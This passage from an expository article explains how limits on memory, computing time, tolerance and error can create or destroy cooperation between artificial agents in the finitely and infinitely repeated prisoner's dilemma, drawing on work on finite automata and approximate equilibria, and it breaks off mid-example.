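# Bounded rationality and deliberate mistakes as routes to cooperation between artificial agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

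## The repeated game and three ways agents get stuck in mutual defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two agents play this game repeatedly and can base each move on the earlier rounds. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 got two colleagues to play it 100 times in a row.

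The colleagues did not defect throughout, although the theory of the day implied they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the mathematician John Nash commented that people cannot reason backwards through a game of a hundred moves. His remark anticipated a large literature on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for limits on an agent's reasoning. Two agents that always find their best move can defect forever, while two agents that have less memory, have less time to compute or make occasional mistakes may end up cooperating. The same limits can also wreck cooperation that already exists. Which happens depends a good deal on why the agents were defecting.

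### Payoffs, best replies and discounting

The payoffs are T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Their usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent plays C | Second agent plays D |
|---|---|---|
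| First agent plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two inequalities define the iterated game. The first, T > R > P > S, makes D the better move against either choice but leaves both agents worse off at DD than at CC. The second, 2R > T + S, stops the agents from doing better by taking turns. Alternating between CD and DC brings each an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

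A best reply is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other agent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round, D is the best reply to every strategy, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Repetition greatly increases the number of possible strategies, because a strategy must specify a move for every history that play could produce. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, count about 10^308 strategies for a game of ten rounds. To compare strategies over a long game, theorists weight later payoffs by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a point in the next round is worth δ points now, and a point in the round after that is worth δ². δ can also represent the probability that another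 round follows.

Suppose the other agent plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2, so two Grim Trigger agents are then in equilibrium. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, at every δ. By the "folk theorem" of repeated games, when the future counts for enough, equilibria exist with almost any amount of cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

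### Five named strategies

The table shows how five strategies respond to an agent that plays C, D, D, C, C no matter what they do. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, also called Pavlov, starts with C here.

| Strategy | Rule | Five rounds | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D | 17 |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other agent's last move | C C D D C | 12 |
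| Generous Tit for Tat | As Tit for Tat, but answer a defection with C with probability q | C C D* D* C | 11 on average at q = 1/3 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Cooperate if both agents made the same move last round, otherwise defect | C C D C C | 10 |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperate until the other agent defects once, then defect for good | C C D D D | 14 |

Each starred D turns into a C with probability q. For the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives q as 25%. But the formula printed beside that figure is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which equals one third.

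Always Defect scores highest, five points ahead of Tit for Tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s. This is because the other agent here follows a script, and defection always scores highest against a script. Cooperation can raise an agent's score only if the other agent's later moves depend on what it does, and an agent that has never seen such dependence has no reason to expect it.

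### Backward induction from a known last round

Suppose two agents know that they will play exactly three rounds, with no discounting. Round 3 is the last, so each agent treats it as a single game and defects. Whatever happens in the current round, each can foresee earning 1 more point after round 2 and 2 more points after round 1. The table adds these future points to each round's payoffs.

| Round | Points foreseen from later rounds | C against C | D against C | C against D | D against D |
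|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the choice, because D still earns 2 more than C against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Both agents therefore defect in all three rounds and collect 3 points each, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 9 each. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it works just as well when the last round is round 100. Always Defect on both sides is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other from every point that play could reach, even those it never does.

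Each step back from the last round requires an agent to know more. In round 3 it needs only to understand its own payoffs. In round 2 it must also know that the other agent is rational, or it could not count on defection in round 3. In round 1 it must also know that the other agent knows this about it. A hundred rounds require about a hundred such layers of knowledge, which game theorists cover by assuming common knowledge of rationality. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the result to the implicit assumption that rational agents have unlimited computing power, which both allows and obliges them to carry out the induction. An agent that cannot count to the last round cannot single it out for defection, so the induction cannot start.

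Backward induction still works when the agents are unsure of the game's exact length, as long as they know an upper bound. If both agents know that the game will end by round 1,000 at the latest, they know they would defect in round 1,000 if they reached it, and they can reason backward from there. If δ is constant and read as the chance of another round, there is no upper bound, so the induction cannot start.

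Backward induction also offers no firm basis for what to do after the other agent cooperates in round 1, as Lindgren and Verendel note. A fully rational agent would not have cooperated, so the move may have been a slip, or the other agent may go on cooperating for a while if it meets cooperation. A single "irrational" move can thus undermine the belief on which continual defection rests.

### Retaliation between fixed rules

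Two Tit for Tat agents that start normally cooperate in every round, whether or not the last round is known. If both have just defected, either because they made errors in the same round or because they were following other strategies until then, each keeps copying the other's defection. The table shows such pairs over five rounds, starting from mutual defection (DD), with and without unprompted cooperation by the first agent from round 2 onwards.

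| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat, no deviation | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Tit for Tat, first agent cooperates once | DD | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Tit for Tat, first agent cooperates twice | DD | CD | CC | CC | CC |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, no deviation | DD | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| Grim Trigger, first agent cooperates twice | DD | CD | CD | DD | DD |

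If one of two Tit for Tat agents stuck in mutual defection cooperates once by mistake, they take turns defecting forever and average 2.5 points a round each. If the same agent cooperates twice in a row, full cooperation resumes. That agent gives up one point in round 2, but by round 3 its total is higher than if it had kept defecting. Discounted from round 2, returning to cooperation is worth 3δ/(1 − δ) and continuing to defect is worth 1/(1 − δ), so returning to cooperation is better whenever δ exceeds 1/3.

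An agent free to work out its best reply to Tit for Tat would therefore stop defecting. These two agents keep defecting because they are committed to the rule. More calculation would help them, whereas in backward induction calculation led to defection.

Some strategies have a built-in remedy, which is to cooperate even after the other agent has defected. Lindgren and Verendel use the name "Convincer" for strategies that cooperate in the first two rounds regardless of what the other agent does in round 1. Omega Tit for Tat, which did very well in tournaments in 2004 and 2005, keeps a running measure of whether the two agents are taking turns defecting. When the measure passes a threshold, the strategy cooperates and resets it. Neither method restores cooperation with a Grim Trigger agent once the other agent has defected.

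### Learning from a partner that defects

A learning agent follows no fixed rule of reply and need not know of any last round. It shifts towards whichever move has scored better. If its partner cooperates in one round out of ten, whatever the learner does, C averages 0.3 points and D averages 1.4, so the learner rightly concludes that D is better. But when the partner is learning too, each agent's defections teach the other to defect. Trying C occasionally does little to correct this, because C scores 0 against a defecting partner where D would have scored 1. If the partner does respond by cooperating a round later, the learner may already have gone back to D, in which case it scores 5 and attributes the gain to defecting.

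Wolfe and Plotkin make the condition exact for a version of the game in which an agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other agent b, with b > c. They describe a strategy by two probabilities, p for cooperating after the other agent cooperates and q for cooperating after it defects. Always Defect is (0, 0), Tit for Tat is (1, 0) and Generous Tit for Tat is (1, q). The difference r = p − q measures how much an agent's behaviour depends on its partner's. If the first agent raises its long-run rate of cooperation, the second agent's rate rises by r times as much, so the first agent loses c and gains b × r for each extra unit of cooperation. Cooperating more therefore raises its payoff only if its partner's r exceeds c/b.

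With c = 1 and b = 2, a partner that cooperates 90% of the time after C and 30% after D has r = 0.6 and returns 1.2 points for each point given up. If the partner cooperates only 60% of the time after C, the return falls to 0.6 and the learner drifts towards defection. Strategies drawn at random have an average r of zero, so at the start cooperation returns nothing on average. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that began with random strategies and repeatedly took a small step in whichever direction most improved their own payoff. When all the agents had the same learning rate, the whole population ended at Always Defect. When their learning rates differed widely, they reached Generous Tit for Tat instead, so selfish learning does not always lead to defection.

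Much the same happens with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each move's long-run payoff. According to *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), if a Q-learner's starting values come from play against a copy that moves at random, Always Defect is the only strategy consistent with those values. This is plausible because defecting against a random partner averages 3 points, while cooperating averages only 1.5. The paper also proves that sufficiently optimistic starting values lead the learners from Always Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

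These learners lack foresight about each other. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Foerster and colleagues in which agents explicitly modeled how their own moves would change the opponent's next round of learning. Those agents learned to play Tit for Tat, while agents trained without such a model kept defecting.

### Limits on rationality and kinds of mistake

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) calls bounded rationality "something of a catch-all phrase". Here it covers four limits, which have different effects.

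A limit on memory or computing time can stop an agent from counting rounds, which backward induction requires. It doesn't help two Tit for Tat agents stuck at DD, because they already remember only one move. An agent that accepts any strategy within some tolerance η of the maximum payoff may no longer be tempted by the small gain from defecting at the very end. The same tolerance can trap a learner, since an agent satisfied with 1 point a round has no reason to leave DD. A limit on the freedom to change strategy, such as a commitment to Tit for Tat, rules out the planned last-round defection but creates the retaliation trap. Inaccurate play can move agents out of mutual defection and just as easily out of mutual cooperation.

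An observer who sees a C after a long run of D cannot tell what caused it, though the cause affects later play. The move may be an accidental error, in which the agent's rule called for D but the agent played the opposite move, as happens with probability e. The rule stays the same afterwards. (Errors of perception, in which an agent misreads the other's move, have similar effects.) The move may also be a random trial, which a learning agent makes with probability ε to find out what the move earns, and the result influences its later choices. Some researchers define ε as the probability of playing the lower-rated move. Others define it as the probability of choosing at random between both moves, so the lower-rated move appears half as often for the same ε.

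The cooperation may also be a deliberate, unprovoked part of the strategy, as with the Convincers. An agent can time the move and repeat it in the next round only if the move is deliberate, and two Tit for Tat agents need this to get out of mutual defection. Generous Tit for Tat is similar. It forgives at random, but the forgiveness is intended, and it never turns a C into a D as an error can.

A limit may make cooperation possible without bringing it about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperative equilibria appear when theorists assume tolerance for small losses, agents with few internal states, or doubt about the other agent's rationality, but many thoroughly uncooperative equilibria remain in each case. Any limit should therefore be judged on whether it starts cooperation between defecting agents, preserves cooperation despite ordinary errors, and survives an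 opponent without the limit. How much a limited agent loses to such an opponent depends on the limit. In a three-round game, an opponent that can count the rounds earns 11 points by playing C, C, D against Grim Trigger, which earns 6. Against an agent whose only limit is that it always cooperates, the same opponent can defect in every round and win by 15 points to 0.

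## Too little memory or computing time to count to the last round

An agent may be unable to identify the last round because it lacks the memory to keep count, or because it lacks the time to check its count before it has to move. Either limit prevents backward induction from starting.

### How a finite automaton plays

A finite automaton, or machine, has a fixed number of internal states, one of which is its starting state. Each state prescribes a move. After every round, a transition rule determines the next state based on the current state and the other agent's move. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger as machines with two states each.

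| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the other agent plays C | Next state if the other agent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| Tit for Tat | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| Grim Trigger | 2 | D | 2 | 2 |

The two machines differ in one entry: when the other agent plays C, Tit for Tat returns from state 2 to state 1, but Grim Trigger stays in state 2. A machine's only memory is its current state. Theorists measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that can play it. Always Defect needs only one state. A strategy that punishes each defection for exactly three rounds needs four, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

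### Why counting takes one state per round

If the other agent cooperates in every round, the machine's input never changes, so its current state determines everything it will do from then on. If it is in the same state in rounds 10 and 15, it will repeat those five rounds until the game ends. A machine that first defects in round 1,000 therefore needs 1,000 states, because if it had been in any state twice by then, it would have defected sooner.

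In a 1,000-round game, an agent with 999 states or fewer that faces Grim Trigger must first defect by round 999 or not at all. An agent that first defects in round j of an N-round game and keeps defecting earns 3(j − 1) + 5 + (N − j) points. For N = 1,000, this is 3,002 points at j = 1,000, 3,000 at j = 999 and 2,998 at j = 998. Cooperating throughout earns 3,000, so only a first defection in the last round does better. Two Grim Trigger machines are therefore in equilibrium if the cap on states is anywhere from 2 to 999. Aaronson gives the same range, at least 2 and fewer than N. Backward induction fails because it relies on strategies that neither machine can play.

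The cap does not keep every cooperative pair in equilibrium. A 500-state machine can cooperate 499 times, defect once and start again. Against Tit for Tat, it gains 2 points in round 500, loses 3 in round 501 when Tit for Tat retaliates, and gains another 2 in round 1,000, where no retaliation can follow. It finishes with 3,001 points, one more than it would get by always cooperating. Two Tit for Tat machines are therefore not in equilibrium at a cap of 500, although neither agent can count close to the last round. The same machine would lose heavily against Grim Trigger, since its first defection would end cooperation for good.

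No cap rules out the equilibrium in which both agents always defect, since one state is enough for it.

### Neyman's theorems and machines that are too busy to count

The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that machines can cooperate even when they have far more states than the game has rounds. His theorem concerns mixed strategies, in which an agent picks its machine at random. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states the theorem for games of N rounds in which the cap on each agent's number of states lies between N^(1/k) and N^k, where k is any positive whole number. If N is at least some threshold N₀, which depends on k, the game has an equilibrium that pays each agent within 1/k of the cooperative payoff per round. For k = 3 and a million rounds, the caps could be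 anywhere from 100 to 10^18 states, provided that a million is at least N₀, for which the survey gives no figure.

*Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) gives the general version, which covers a series of games numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The game's length and both caps must be at least n, and one of the two caps must grow more slowly than exponentially in n. As n increases, the equilibrium payoffs per round approach the full set of possible averages that give each agent at least what it can guarantee itself (1 point here). That set includes 3 points each, 1 point each, and a split of about 4.33 to 1, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is one of the possible outcomes.

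Neyman notes in his survey that once both caps reach exp(cN), where c is a constant that depends on the game, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defection throughout. A machine with a separate state for every sequence of moves it could meet can play any strategy. This takes 2^N − 1 states, or about 10^301 for a game of 1,000 rounds.

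A machine with a million states can easily count to 1,000, so something other than its size must prevent it from counting the rounds. Mor and Rosenschein describe the usual method as "exhausting" the machine. Equilibrium play follows a pattern so complicated that the machine needs all its states to play it, leaving none for counting.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the machine can have at most 2,600 states. In the first three rounds, the other agent plays a random one of the eight possible sequences of C and D, and then it cooperates. The machine must cooperate during the opening and for 300 rounds after it, then defect once as a starting signal and play the same sequence back. If it makes a mistake, or defects at any other time, the other agent defects for good. During the 300 rounds the machine's input is always C, so only its state can record which sequence it received and how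 many rounds remain before the signal. Each combination of sequence and round leads to a different series of later moves, so no two can share a state, and the machine needs 8 × 300 = 2,400 states for this stretch alone. It has fewer than 200 to spare, but timing a defection for the end of the 693 rounds after the playback would take roughly 390 additional states, even if the machine reused some of its others.

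The agent could free 300 states by giving up on one of the eight sequences. But one time in eight it would then fail the test and lose about 2 points in each remaining round. The expected loss is more than 170 points, compared with a 2-point gain at the end.

Larger machines require longer sequences. An opening of 20 moves allows about a million different sequences, which would use up some 300 million states. Each extra move doubles the number of sequences but adds only two rounds, one at the start and one when the machine plays the sequence back. A long game can therefore use up the states of even a very large machine in a small share of its rounds, as long as the machine's size grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

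### Charging a clock tick for each comparison

Mor and Rosenschein limit computing time instead. In their example, two software agents search the internet for articles and exchange what they find by sending each other packets simultaneously. Sending an empty packet costs $1, sending a useful one costs $2 and receiving a useful one is worth $3. In the usual notation, T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2.

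The game lasts for N ticks of a clock, and both agents learn N at the start. At each tick an agent can play C or D. If one agent has not moved by the end of the tick, it has "waited", and both get 0. If both wait, they get H, which is zero or less. Every comparison takes at least one tick. An agent can make one comparison and move in the same tick, but if it needs a second comparison, it is late. Mor and Rosenschein must also limit design time or memory, because otherwise a designer could write out a strategy for every possible N and the agent would have nothing left to compute.

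For agents with unlimited computing power, the option to wait makes no difference as long as P > 0 > H. Defecting then always earns more than waiting, so the agents defect throughout, as in the ordinary game. The packet example doesn't meet this condition because sending an empty packet costs a dollar and sending nothing is free.

Grim Trigger in this game also punishes lateness. The agent plays C as long as its partner does, and after any D or wait it plays D until the end. Checking the partner's last move takes one comparison per tick, so two Grim Trigger agents are never late. With the usual payoffs and N = 1,000, each earns 3,000 points.

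The proof that neither agent can do better has three steps:

1. A defection before the last tick sets off permanent retaliation and brings no net gain. Only a defection at tick N could pay.
2. To defect exactly then, the agent must compare a counter with a number close to N. This takes a tick of its own, so the agent waits, and its partner defects from the next tick on.
3. At best, the agent cooperates for N − 2 ticks, waits once and ends with one mutual defection. It earns (N − 2)R + P, which is more than NR only if P > 2R. As R is positive and larger than P, that is impossible.

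In the example, the agent would get 998 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 2,995 points, five fewer than by cooperating.

The result depends on how much computation fits into a tick. Mor and Rosenschein allow an agent fewer than log₂ N elementary operations per tick, each of which compares two binary digits. For N = 1,000, log₂ N is 9.97, so the agent has at most nine operations. Checking whether the partner played C or D takes one. Checking a counter against 1,000, which has ten binary digits, takes ten, so the check does not finish until the second tick. An agent with ten operations per tick that stopped watching its partner could check the counter on time, defect at tick 1,000 and earn 3,002 points, so two Grim Trigger agents would no longer be in equilibrium.

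Even nine operations can be enough if comparisons count as operations but advancing the counter does not. The agent can then leave out the last binary digit, because the first nine digits of the counter match those of 1,000 for the first time at tick 1,000, when the agent needs to defect. The proof thus relies on the agent checking the counter in addition to checking its partner, and an agent that knows its partner plays Grim Trigger does not need to check the partner.

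The limit also has to be very tight, because doubling the length of the game adds only one binary digit to the counter. Checking the counter in a game of a million ticks takes 20 operations. Ordinary processors compare 64 binary digits in one step, so under this definition they would count as limited only in games of more than 10^19 ticks. The model suits agents for which the check is slow compared with the pace of the game.

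### What happens when a move goes wrong

Mor and Rosenschein's main objection to the automaton results is that cooperation that depends on using up the machine's memory collapses when there is noise. In the example with eight sequences, a single wrong move while the machine plays the sequence back would cause almost 700 rounds of defection. Their own equilibrium has a similar weakness, since a packet that arrives a tick late counts as a wait. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each tick, two Grim Trigger agents will get through 1,000 ticks without a slip in only about 14% of games.

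Mor and Rosenschein propose letting agents leave their partners. An agent that plays "Opt-for-Tat" cooperates, but leaves as soon as its partner does anything else, and after a delay it receives a new partner at random. If each new partner is cooperative with probability q, and finding one takes r rounds on average, the agent can expect to earn at least NR minus a constant, [(r + 1)R − S]/q. With q = 1/4 and r = 2, the constant is 36 points, so the agent can expect at least 2,964 of a possible 3,000 points. The strategy relies on a supply of cooperative partners, and they advise designers to include some from the start. Leaving achieves nothing among agents with unlimited memory and computing time, because they would defect against every partner.

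Small machines can also recover from errors without changing partners. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, studied an infinitely repeated game in which each agent receives a private, sometimes incorrect signal of the other's move. With only two-state machines allowed, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift was essentially the only equilibrium that led to cooperation, because it returns to cooperation after a false signal. Romero's game has no last round to count to, so the limit on states helps by excluding other strategies.

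### When one machine is larger than the other

Cooperation can survive when only one of the agents is unable to count to the last round. Suppose a two-state Grim Trigger machine meets a 1,000-state machine that also punishes any defection forever, but defects in round 1,000 regardless. They cooperate for 999 rounds, and the larger machine wins by 3,002 points to 2,997. The smaller agent would score more by defecting just before the larger one does, but with a cap of 997 states the latest it could defect is round 997, which would earn it only 2,996. Neither agent can gain by changing its machine, so the pair is in equilibrium. The limited agent scores 3 points less than it would against an equally limited partner. Neyman's 1998 theorem likewise restricts the growth of only one of the two agents' caps.

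*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies zero-sum games between a larger and a smaller machine, where one's gain is the other's loss. It shows that as both machines grow, the larger one gains no lasting advantage, even if its size is a polynomial of the smaller one's, such as its square or cube. The smaller machine can keep the larger one from predicting its moves by repeating a long random sequence, which the larger one has too few states to work out.

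A machine can predict a smaller machine's moves once it has exponentially more states. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold near 2^m states when the smaller machine has m states and each agent has two moves. In the method described in Neyman's survey, the larger machine plays the best reply to one guess at the smaller machine's cycle of moves, and changes to another guess whenever a move doesn't fit. With enough states, it will very probably find a guess that keeps fitting. The larger machine needs on the order of a thousand states to predict a machine with 10, and about 10^30 to predict one with 100.

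In the prisoner's dilemma, being able to predict the smaller agent doesn't help the larger machine punish it. The worst the larger machine can do is defect, which limits the smaller agent to 1 point a round and requires no prediction. The smaller agent can always secure that point by defecting too, so the threat that sustains cooperation is equally strong whichever machine is larger.

### Why a price per state is worse than a cap

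Under a cap on the number of states, an agent can use every state it is allowed. If each state instead reduces its payoff, the agent does better by removing any it doesn't need, including those that deter its partner from defecting.

Rubinstein (1986) studied the infinitely repeated game, which has no last round and in which cooperation should be easy to sustain. In his model, an agent chooses a machine that achieves the highest possible average payoff and, among those machines, one with the fewest states. This amounts to subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff in each round for every state the machine has, whether or not it uses that state.

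Two Grim Trigger machines that meet under these conditions never use their D states. Either agent can drop its D state, which leaves a one-state machine that always cooperates, and still earn 3 points a round. But its partner can then switch to Always Defect and earn 5, and the first agent's best reply is to defect too. Cooperation between two Tit for Tat machines breaks down in the same way. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the decay of institutions and human abilities that nobody uses.

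A threat can survive only if the machine also uses the states that carry it out in normal play. Rubinstein requires that at every stage of the game neither agent should want to change its machine or be able to remove a state. Full cooperation cannot meet this requirement. The agents can still defect permanently, or mix rounds in which only the first cooperates with rounds in which only the second does, for example by taking turns.

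Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, require only that neither agent would want a different machine at the start of the game. This makes some cooperation possible again, if the agents use their punishment states in the opening rounds. For example, two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift machines that start with D defect once and then cooperate forever. Neither agent can drop its D state, because if it cooperated in round 1, the other machine would keep defecting.

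Whether this pair is in equilibrium depends on the payoffs. Rubinstein's 1986 paper uses 3, 2, 0 and −1. Always Defect then averages 1.5 a round against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, while cooperating earns 2, so the equilibrium holds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Always Defect alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as cooperating. The agent would then switch to Always Defect because it needs one state fewer.

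*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) finds that Always Defect is the only evolutionarily stable machine when agents rank machines by average payoff and then by number of states. A machine is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers cannot displace it once everyone uses it.

For any population whose machines have two or more states and cooperate at least some of the time, Volij constructs a second machine with the same number of states. It plays exactly the same moves against the first, but its transitions ignore what the other agent does. The two machines have equal payoffs and sizes, so the second can spread by chance. Because the second machine doesn't respond to defection, Always Defect earns at least as much against it as the other machines do, and with a single state. Always Defect can then invade. A population of Always Defect can't be invaded this way, because no other one-state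 machine does as well against it.

This conclusion depends on how the model penalizes memory. Volij contrasts it with earlier work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, who compared machines by their average payoff against the whole mixed population and counted states only to break ties. By that standard, stable machines cooperate almost all the time. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, still penalize memory but let agents choose their machines at random. They prove that every feasible payoff that gives each agent at least what it can guarantee itself is again possible in equilibrium, including the payoff from full cooperation.

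Whether agents cooperate also depends on what they are penalized for. In simulations from 1996, a genetic algorithm evolved finite automata for the finitely repeated game by copying the more successful machines and recombining their parts. The first generation defected often, but the population came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when machines were penalized for their size, but not when they were penalized for each change of state. The table, which shows how four machines fare against Grim Trigger over 1,000 rounds, suggests why.

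| Machine | Points | States | Changes of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 3,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate for 999 rounds, then defect | 3,002 | 1,000 | 999 |

Penalising machines for their size favours Always Cooperate over Grim Trigger, and once unconditional cooperators are common, Always Defect can exploit them. Penalising changes of state doesn't lower Grim Trigger's score while cooperation lasts. This penalty falls almost entirely on the machine that counts rounds, which loses its 2-point advantage if the penalty is more than about 0.002 points per change.

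Cooperation in such simulations may still be temporary. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to its restricted set of strategies, which left the game with many cooperative equilibria and none based on pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finitely repeated game, defectors eventually exploited the cooperators to extinction. Before that, partial cooperation could flourish for so long that anyone who stopped the simulation then would have mistaken it for the final result.

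## Accepting nearly best payoffs, and doubting the other agent's rationality

An agent that can count to the last round still gains very little by defecting there. In a 100-round game against Grim Trigger, it earns 300 points by cooperating throughout and 302 by defecting only in round 100. Nash made this point in 1950 when commenting on the RAND experiment. *The Social Contract, the Game of Life* (Skyrms, 2022) quotes his comment that two such trigger strategies are "very nearly at equilibrium".

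### Equilibrium with a tolerance

The economist Roy Radner formalized this observation by defining an approximate equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain more than a tolerance η in average payoff per round by changing only its own strategy. When η = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium.

Against Grim Trigger, no deviation earns more than defecting in the last round. That gains 2 points, or 0.02 per round over 100 rounds, so η = 0.02 is enough to support cooperation throughout. Over 1,000 rounds, η = 0.002 is enough.

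Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, applied the idea to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. A cartel can survive for any given time in some approximate equilibria if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. When there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

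A tolerance adds equilibria without removing any, so two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium. With η = 0.02, an agent facing Always Defect can also cooperate in two of the 100 rounds, losing 1 point each time. Two such moves in a row by one agent would end mutual defection between a pair of Tit for Tat agents, but an agent has no reason under the definition to make them.

Cooperation to the end also requires both agents to be tolerant. Skyrms points out that different individuals have different tolerances. If one agent has none, it defects in round 100 and wins by 302 points to 297. The tolerant agent could have earned 300 by defecting in round 99, so it falls short by 0.03 points per round and needs a higher tolerance than before to keep cooperating with such a partner.

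### When to measure the gain

Radner's definition spreads the 2-point loss over 100 rounds, but an agent in round 100 chooses between 3 points and 5, so cooperating loses it the full 2 points. Discounting can similarly make the loss look small. With δ = 0.95, 2 points in round 100 are worth only about 0.012 points at the start of the game.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, therefore measure the gain from a deviation at the moment the agent would make it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gains 1 point in the current round. For any tolerance below 1 point, the only equilibrium by their standard in a finite game is to defect in every round. The same holds for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting in the last round gains at least 1 point whatever the other agent does, and backward induction then rules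 out cooperation in every earlier round.

A tolerance of 2 points at the moment of choice would allow cooperation through round 100. Mailath and colleagues show that if agents don't randomize, their strategies meet the standard with tolerance η exactly when they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original's by at most η/2. With a tolerance of 2, each payoff can change by up to 1 point. Raising the last round's reward from 3 to 4 and lowering its temptation from 5 to 4 would remove the reason to defect.

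Radner also proposed a stricter version of his definition, which averages the gain over the rounds still to be played. Suppose two agents follow Grim Trigger but plan to defect in the last few rounds. Defecting one round earlier than planned gains 2 points, so with m rounds left, counting the current one, the average gain is 2/m. The agents can keep cooperating as long as 2/m is at most η.

| Tolerance η | Rounds that must remain | Cooperative rounds out of 100 | Cooperative rounds out of 1,000 |
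|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 901 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 61 | 961 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 81 | 981 |

The tolerance that supported 100 rounds of cooperation under the original definition now supports only one. The loss is small in a long game.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, criticize limits on both the average and the total shortfall. A small average shortfall can add up to a large total. With η = 0.02, for example, an agent can forgo 20,000 points over a million rounds. Limiting the total avoids this, but near the end of the game even a small total can be large relative to what the agent can still earn. They prove that long games between patient agents have cooperative equilibria that satisfy both a fixed limit on the total and an arbitrarily small limit on the average. The proof covers every pair of average payoffs that gives each agent at least what it can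 guarantee itself, so cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes.

It is also unclear why an agent would accept a nearly best payoff. Mailath and colleagues argue that an agent able to calculate its shortfall at the start should also foresee that its partner will want to defect at the end. Either the agent doesn't look ahead, or neither agent can change its strategy later. Measuring the gain at the moment of deviation avoids this problem, but an agent that has checked that it is within η of the best payoff has already done the work needed to find the best strategy. The agents might instead miscalculate payoffs, but then they could hardly carry out backward induction flawlessly. For software, the inability to change strategy is the most plausible of these explanations, since a designer can choose a program before the game and leave it unchanged.

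### Very small tolerances and partial cooperation

Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, shows that very small tolerances can support full cooperation until very near the end of the game. Behavior near the end depends very little on the size of the tolerance. The result holds for smooth games, in which agents choose from a continuous range of moves, as firms do when they set their output, but not for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can only cooperate or defect.

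An example with partial cooperation suggests how a tiny tolerance can have such a large effect. Suppose each agent chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and an agent that cooperates fully loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. If either agent falls below the agreed level, both stop cooperating for good. Each agent tolerates a total loss of 0.01 points, measured when it chooses.

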